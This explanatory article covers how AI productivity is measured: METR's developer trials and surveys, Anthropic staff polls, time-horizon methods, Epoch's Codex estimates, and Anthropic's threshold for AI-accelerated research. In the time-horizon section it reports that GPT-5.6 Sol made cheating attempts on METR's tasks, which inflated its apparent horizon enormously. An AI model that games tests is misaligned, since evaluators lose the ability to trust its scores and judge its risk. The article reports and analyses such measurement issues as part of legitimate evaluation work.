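In earlier experiments, researchers either timed people on artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, or let them do real work and counted lines of code, commits or pull requests. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) wanted to study real work using an outcome that AI couldn't inflate. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

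The developers listed bugs and features they planned to work on anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or without it. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each completed task because that might have led them to split their tasks or lower their standards.

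The table converts the results into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

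The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The other two terms account for the expected length of the task. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, which was an increase of 19%.

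Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the work by hand.

It is less clear why the developers thought AI had made them faster. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at judging time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

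### Objections to the 2025 result

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects. The developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The result is therefore a poor guide for people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

Some critics attributed the slowdown to inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. That developer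 was slower with AI, and including them reduces the experienced group's speedup to roughly zero.

Developers might also have been slower with AI because they did more work on each task. They wrote more code per forecast hour with it, although the difference was not statistically significant. But those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The developers reported their own times, which show a 24% slowdown on tasks with screen recordings, compared with 25% when measured by the length of the recordings.

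The small sample is a more serious limit. Sixteen developers are enough to cast doubt on a large speedup in this setting, but the confidence interval comes close to including zero. The models are also long out of date. The trial's most lasting result may be the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of the AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect.

### Why METR stopped trusting the design

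METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

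The new estimates show a speedup instead of a slowdown, but both intervals include zero. The smaller gain among new developers is surprising because their projects included smaller and newer ones, and Becker and colleagues had expected AI to help more on such projects. The result may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing from the trial.

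METR knew that its study was missing some developers and tasks. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

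Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 1.8 hours each and the other two take 0.8 hours each, so all ten take 16 hours instead of 20, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most from the trial, the remaining eight take 14.4 hours instead of 16, and the measured saving is only 10%.

Not every problem biases the result in the same direction.

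| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Developers who rely on AI decline to take part | Too low |
| Lower pay makes more of them decline | Too low |
| Developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up most | Too low |
| Developers abandon tasks they have to do by hand | Too low, if they abandon the slowest ones |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Too low, if they count the whole wait as time on the task |
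| Finished work differs in quality with and without AI | Too low if AI's version is better, too high if it is worse |
| Developers choose tasks that suit AI | Time saved may overstate the value gained |

The fifth problem is that time per task has no single meaning when a developer does other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes, and then checks the agent's code for 10 minutes. The task took 60 minutes by the clock but 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI either saved no time or made the developer three times as fast, depending on which figure they report.

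Some people now run several agents at once, and an experiment in which people finish one task before starting the next would miss any gain from this. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined the Claude Code sessions of seven of METR's technical staff. The person with the largest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others, though this is only a correlation.

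METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and only weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a somewhat stronger claim, that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20% using values deliberately chosen to favour a high number. But the adjustment relied on results from participants, so it can't rule out much larger gains among those who refused.

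METR could pay participants more and run shorter, more intensive trials. It also considered assigning each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Participants would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

### What technical workers report

Surveys are much cheaper than experiments and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers.

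Survey respondents separately estimated how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to themselves, their team or their managers (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, 1.4 to 2 times for value.

On one of the value questions, respondents also gave estimates for the past and future. The medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2027 figure is a forecast, and the 2025 figure relies on memory, which could be wrong. Becker and colleagues found a slowdown in spring 2025, although their trial measured how long tasks took and covered different people.

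METR advised caution about the survey results, partly because only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey. Answers to two questions that should have matched also differed noticeably. Someone who said they would have needed two months to produce last month's value without AI should also have said that they would have produced about half that value in one month without it.

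Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overreacted to it. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do.

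### Anthropic's staff poll

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, 130 members of its research teams compared their output using its Mythos Preview model with their output without any AI. The median estimate was four times as much output with the model. Anthropic says it asked about output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". It thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about this definition.

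An earlier poll of 16 people who used Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lower figure, according to a commenter on Redwood Research's article about the fourfold claim. Their estimates ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Mythos Preview was a stronger model, but 16 people are too few to establish how much of the difference between the polls came from the model.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that AI was about as useful to Anthropic as making all its technical staff 1.55 times as fast at everything. He suspected that well-informed employees who had considered the question would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. His guess is no better documented than the poll, but he was answering a clearer question. An employee could truthfully say that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even if the company would be much better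 off with staff who did everything four times as fast.

Developers in the 2025 trial estimated that AI cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. They were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce METR's median of 2 to about 1.3 and Anthropic's 4 to about 2.7. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured whether people who use today's agents make the same error. Still, they suggest that companies should be cautious about using such polls to decide whether they have reached a safety threshold.

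METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be better placed to judge than people assessing themselves.

### The same work without AI

Even people with perfect memories and no bias would disagree about how much AI helps, because AI changes which tasks they do. "The same work without AI" could mean the tasks they did before AI or the tasks they do now.

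METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

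There are two ways to calculate the uplift:

uplift on old tasks = hours for the old tasks by hand / hours for the old tasks with AI

uplift on new tasks = hours for the new tasks by hand / hours for the new tasks with AI

The old tasks take 8 hours by hand and 6 with AI, an uplift of 1.33. The new tasks would take 12 hours by hand but take 8 with AI, an uplift of 1.5. Both figures are correct for the same engineer using the same tool.

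The uplift in value depends on how much the engineer's employer wants more pull requests without more documents. For illustration, METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Under that assumption, value rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41. The table also includes METR's more extreme case, in which a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

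| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks in a day | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| New tasks in a day | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The uplift in value falls between the other two in both cases. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that this holds more generally, assuming that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

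The first example shows why. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix of work and do a third more of everything. The engineer prefers a different mix, so the new mix must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Before AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of today's mix in a day but preferred the old mix. The old mix was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, so value can't have risen by more than half. Economists use the same reasoning for the cost of living. Last year's shopping basket and this year's give different rates of inflation, and the true change lies between them.

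This depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. The developers in the 2025 trial chose to use a tool that slowed them down because they thought it was making them faster. If people choose their tasks based on beliefs that are just as wrong, the uplift on new tasks could even be lower than on old ones.

Anthropic asked staff about projects they would have worked on "regardless", which seems to mean the tasks they did before AI. If staff answered on that basis, and accurately, value rose at least fourfold. METR guesses that they were thinking of their current tasks instead, in which case fourfold is closer to an upper limit on the increase in value. The tasks in METR's own trials probably fall somewhere between these two mixes of tasks, because developers chose them knowing that they might or might not have AI, so the trial results are harder to compare with either kind of uplift.

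### Tasks that people do only because of AI

The gap is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose an academic who works 40 hours a week now spends four of them using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The other 36 hours are unchanged, so the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, and the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. But if the website is worth only slightly more than the four hours of ordinary work it replaced, the academic is hardly more productive.

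Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. One of them began building personal apps once Claude could make a working one in a single attempt. Months of work now took minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

METR used an AI model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of its staff's coding sessions in January 2026, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gives time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, 3.5 were for work that the employee wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight without AI.

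These savings also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, an overall speedup of 2.5 times. The AI model also tended to give longer estimates than the staff did. METR therefore treats the savings as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's Codex project, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

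A single category of work can also hide a shift between tasks. METR discusses Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for 11% of wages, and that it makes these tasks about five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives roughly 0.17. Weighting by the old mix of tasks should make this estimate cautious. But within a category such as document writing, people may use Claude only for the documents it handles best, so the fivefold gain may not apply to all the documents they used to write.

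METR's pilot comparing two Claude models on a fixed research task avoids the main problems of its second trial. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold the tasks AI would speed up most. But because the task is fixed, the pilot can't measure what people gain by switching to different work.

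## Human working time as a measure of task size

Researchers can also measure a task's size by how long it takes a person. If a skilled person needs four hours to fix a bug, the fix is a four-hour task, whether it adds 200 lines or deletes them. People now cite human working time in claims about AI much as they cited line counts in claims about programmers. METR uses it to describe what AI can do, and Epoch AI has used it to estimate how much engineers produce with AI's help.

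Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an AI with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

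### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. In two examples given by The Decoder, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a classifier and about four hours to train an image model that resists attempts to fool it.

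METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

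The AI then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which METR (2026) describes in a research note from March. An equivalent way to write it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(h / t)

where p is the probability that the AI completes a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and k measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. Each time the task doubles in length, the log-odds fall by k. METR chooses the h and k that best fit each model's results.

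Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and its log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling.

| Length of task for a person | Log-odds | Chance that the AI completes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.4 | 92% |
| 4 hours | 1.2 | 77% |
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | −0.6 | 35% |

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. The task has to be 1.39 / 0.6, or 2.31, doublings shorter than 16 hours, which makes the 80% horizon about 3.2 hours. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of just under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

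A model's chance of success varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

### Published horizons and the measurement ceiling

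The table shows how quickly horizons have grown. The figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 are from January 2026. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models may be slightly high.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
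| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth since 2023 has been faster, but its measured speed depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

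By spring 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. Mythos Preview's time horizon was, in METR's words, "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". In May, METR added a notice to its website saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near this ceiling, odd details can change the result a lot. METR tried changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A model that fails a few easy tasks gets a flatter curve, and with few long tasks to constrain the other end, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. In a separate check, METR left out the tasks it had made public. Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about seven hours,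 mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks.

The rule for scoring cheating made an even larger difference to the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found in June that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lower figure is the better guide to useful work, since an employer wouldn't normally accept a result a programmer got by cheating. But it could understate the model's ability if the model would have completed some of those tasks honestly.

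METR released an update with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The new tasks made longer horizons measurable, but at that rate a task set that can measure a one-week horizon will need to measure a one-month horizon in about eight months.

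### Which old problems human time solves

Measuring tasks by human working time removes the language paradox because the size of a task no longer depends on the code. If METR asked for a program that calculates late fees, an AI would get the same credit for a four-line function, a nine-line function, or a much longer version in assembly language, so padding the code wouldn't help. The two-day fix that deleted 200 lines from the accounting program would count as a 16-hour task.

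Human time still measures effort rather than value. A feature that nobody wants is a 16-hour task if it takes 16 hours to build. METR avoids some of this problem because it uses the unit to measure whether an AI can do a given task, not how many hours of work it has produced. Adding up the hours to measure output would again count unwanted features the same as useful ones.

The unit also depends on who does the work. METR's website explains that its contractors have never seen the task before. Its two-hour tasks are therefore ones that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might be much faster. If a bug would take a newcomer four hours and the person who maintains the code 30 minutes, an AI with a four-hour horizon might have an even chance of fixing it, but would save the maintainer at most half an hour. A company that valued the fix at four hours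 of its own engineer's time would overstate its value eightfold.

People with similar backgrounds also take different amounts of time on the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, a much wider spread than the roughly 20% by which two function point raters typically differed. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise. Experts' estimates of task length are less accurate, with 80% of them within a factor of four. METR relies on these estimates most for the longest tasks, and had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

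This noise can push the top horizons upwards. Suppose several tasks each take 10 hours, but experts' guesses range from 3 hours to 30. A model that completes the tasks labelled 30 hours will seem able to do 30-hour tasks when it has only done 10-hour ones. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 25% to 40%, though METR emphasised that the size of the correction was very uncertain.

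Other choices push horizons down. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, so if one person finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after eight hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between two people's times, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

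The growth rate is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because a constant bias cancels out in comparisons over time. The main exception is an error that varies with task length. For example, if METR gives its hardest tasks to its fastest people, long tasks will look shorter than they are and growth will look slower. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and asked METR to provide it.

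### Whether every doubling means the same

METR's graph shows each doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

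Overall, tasks that took people longer were harder for AI, but among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly varied with human time. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A horizon between 2 and 30 minutes can also mislead readers about which tasks an AI can do, since 4-minute and 15-minute tasks were about equally hard for it.

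This problem mostly affects older models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's estimates. When they scored each model's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's numbers may therefore compare models well even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a model can do. The bigger worry is that another flat or steep stretch could appear for tasks longer than those in their data. A model's horizon might then rise from one week to one month with little real improvement, or barely move while the model improves a great deal.

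Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. If so, the graph can't show that AI is improving exponentially. It can still show that models are completing increasingly long tasks, as measured by human working time, which is more useful to an employer than a score with no units.

METR accepts part of this criticism. In its March note, it calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model, and lists this and the choice of tasks as the biggest sources of uncertainty. It replies that most reasonable changes to the calculation give results within the published intervals, which are very wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally but still treats the rise from about five hours in two and a half months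 as evidence of unexpectedly fast progress. This is a reasonable way to read the graph, but a milestone set at exactly 12 hours would need more precision than METR can offer.

### Asking AI to estimate human time

Timing people is slow and expensive, and no company would pay an engineer to redo all its finished work without AI. Epoch AI instead asked AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken. It studied the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to mid-June 2026. The main results cover 41 core contributors.

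For each merged pull request, three models from different companies read the description, commit messages, line counts and a sample of the changed code. They estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to make the same change alone and without AI. Epoch took the median estimate and divided it equally among the days on which the contributor made commits for that pull request. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

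| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Days with at least 12 estimated hours | Days with at least 24 estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By spring 2026, about one day in twelve contained more work than an engineer could have done by hand in 24 hours. That share had quadrupled in a year, although the first quarter's figure is uncertain because it covers only 101 days. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 5.8%, compared with 6.8% to 9.9% for the last quarter. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every day were independent, and many of the days belong to the same people.

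The three models ranked pull requests in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but their estimates of the hours differed more. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also gave the models more time to think on 20 pull requests, which changed the median estimate by about 10%. Giving them the full code and tools for reading files made almost no further difference.

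These checks show that the estimates are fairly consistent, but all three models could be wrong in the same direction. METR had found that AI estimates were within a factor of two or three of people's own, but it used full transcripts of coding sessions, and Epoch warns that the result may not apply to its own method. If the models' estimates were double the true figure, a day with 24 estimated hours would contain 12 hours of work, which some engineers manage without AI.

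Commit dates add another uncertainty. Suppose a pull request would take 36 hours by hand and its author works on it for two days. If the author commits on both days, each day counts as 18 hours of work. If the author commits everything on the second day, that day counts as all 36 hours and is grouped with the days whose output no human could match.

Wordy code can inflate estimates of working time, as it does line counts. Epoch told the models that lines are a weak signal of effort, since renaming something in 500 places is quick and 60 lines of difficult logic can take a day. But it also asked for the time needed to write the exact code that was merged. If an agent writes 600 lines of real logic where an engineer would have needed 200, the estimate should include the time for all 600. Part of the increase could therefore reflect longer solutions. METR's horizon avoids this problem because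 it is based on fixed tasks rather than on the code an agent produces.

Epoch treats its figures only as an upper bound on the time AI saves. The trend is still good evidence that, on more days than before, these engineers produce an amount of code that would be very hard to write by hand. It doesn't show the average speedup or how much users gained from the extra work.

### Why a long horizon doesn't automate a job

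According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's graph often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects the simplest version of this argument, that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do any job done in eight-hour days. The contractors it times lack the background knowledge that employees have. Its tasks come from a few fields, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score.

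The success rate also matters. Suppose an engineer's week consists of ten four-hour tasks, and the company has the AI from the earlier example, which has a 16-hour horizon. The AI should complete about 77% of the tasks, but someone has to find out which ones. If the engineer spends an hour checking each task and redoes the failures by hand, the week's work takes 10 hours of checking and about 9 hours of rework. The AI saves the engineer about half the week, but the company still needs the engineer.

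A program checks the results in METR's tests, which makes checking easier and may also make the tasks unusually easy for AI companies to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model practises and is rewarded for success, which works best when a computer can recognise success quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to this. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is harder, since the results may take months to appear and people may disagree about them.

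METR has found evidence of this gap. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. For the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

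There is a similar gap in real office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A job can also be easier to automate than its length suggests. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or AI agents could work on them at once. An employee who answers forty unrelated one-hour questions a week has a 40-hour job made of one-hour tasks, and an AI with a time horizon of a few hours might do most of it. Someone who spends the week on one difficult bug, where each fix reveals another problem, has a task closer to 40 hours.

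## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of AI research

A time horizon describes what one model can do. Anthropic also has to judge how fast its models are improving, because its rules for managing severe risks from them, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for progress. The threshold is met when AI has roughly doubled the company's pace of progress. The worry is that models that help build better models could improve faster than people can test them and prepare safeguards.

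In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. By November 10, it had decided that it had reached the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### What the threshold requires

The October 2024 version of the policy measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Progress would reach the threshold if the effective compute of the world's best model grew, or seemed likely to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

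Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concentrated on full automation and rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR objected in May that the argument overlooked large accelerations short of full automation. An AI that does four fifths of the work on every experiment hasn't fully automated research, but the company using it may still be progressing twice as fast.

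Anthropic revised the policy in July, as section 1.3.1 of its August risk report describes. In Cotra's paraphrase, the new threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. SiliconANGLE quotes a shorter wording from the August report, "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

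Doubling the fastest sustained rate is harder than doubling the average rate. If a capability index rose by 10 points a year for four years and 16 points a year for two, the average was 12 points a year. Doubling the average would require 24 points a year, while doubling the fastest sustained rate would require 32.

| Term | What someone has to measure | Choices that can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
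| Pace | Capability at several dates | Which tasks to test, and whether to date a model by its release or its first use inside the company |
| Doubling | The pace now divided by the pace before | Which earlier period to use, and whose models |
| Sustained | Whether the pace lasts over several models | How many months or models are enough |
| Attributable to AI | How fast the company would have progressed without AI | How much credit to give hiring, computing power and people's own ideas |

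Thomas Kwa of METR put researcher uplift at Anthropic above 2, but uplift measures only one input to the pace of research, so it can't show whether the company has reached the threshold.

### Anthropic's evidence up to August

The February risk report relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR's May review concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no"; in a survey of 16 people, for example, one answer is about 6% of the total.

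According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also drew on internal tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which was public. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

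Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company also said it was less confident in this judgment than before.

The version that METR saw privately had more detail. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

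METR's complaint is fair. No measure of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public statement was equally consistent with a speedup of 1.2, so someone who read only that statement couldn't have known that the company was so close to 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

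### METR's estimate of the pace

On the same day, METR released its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on test scores supplied by Anthropic.

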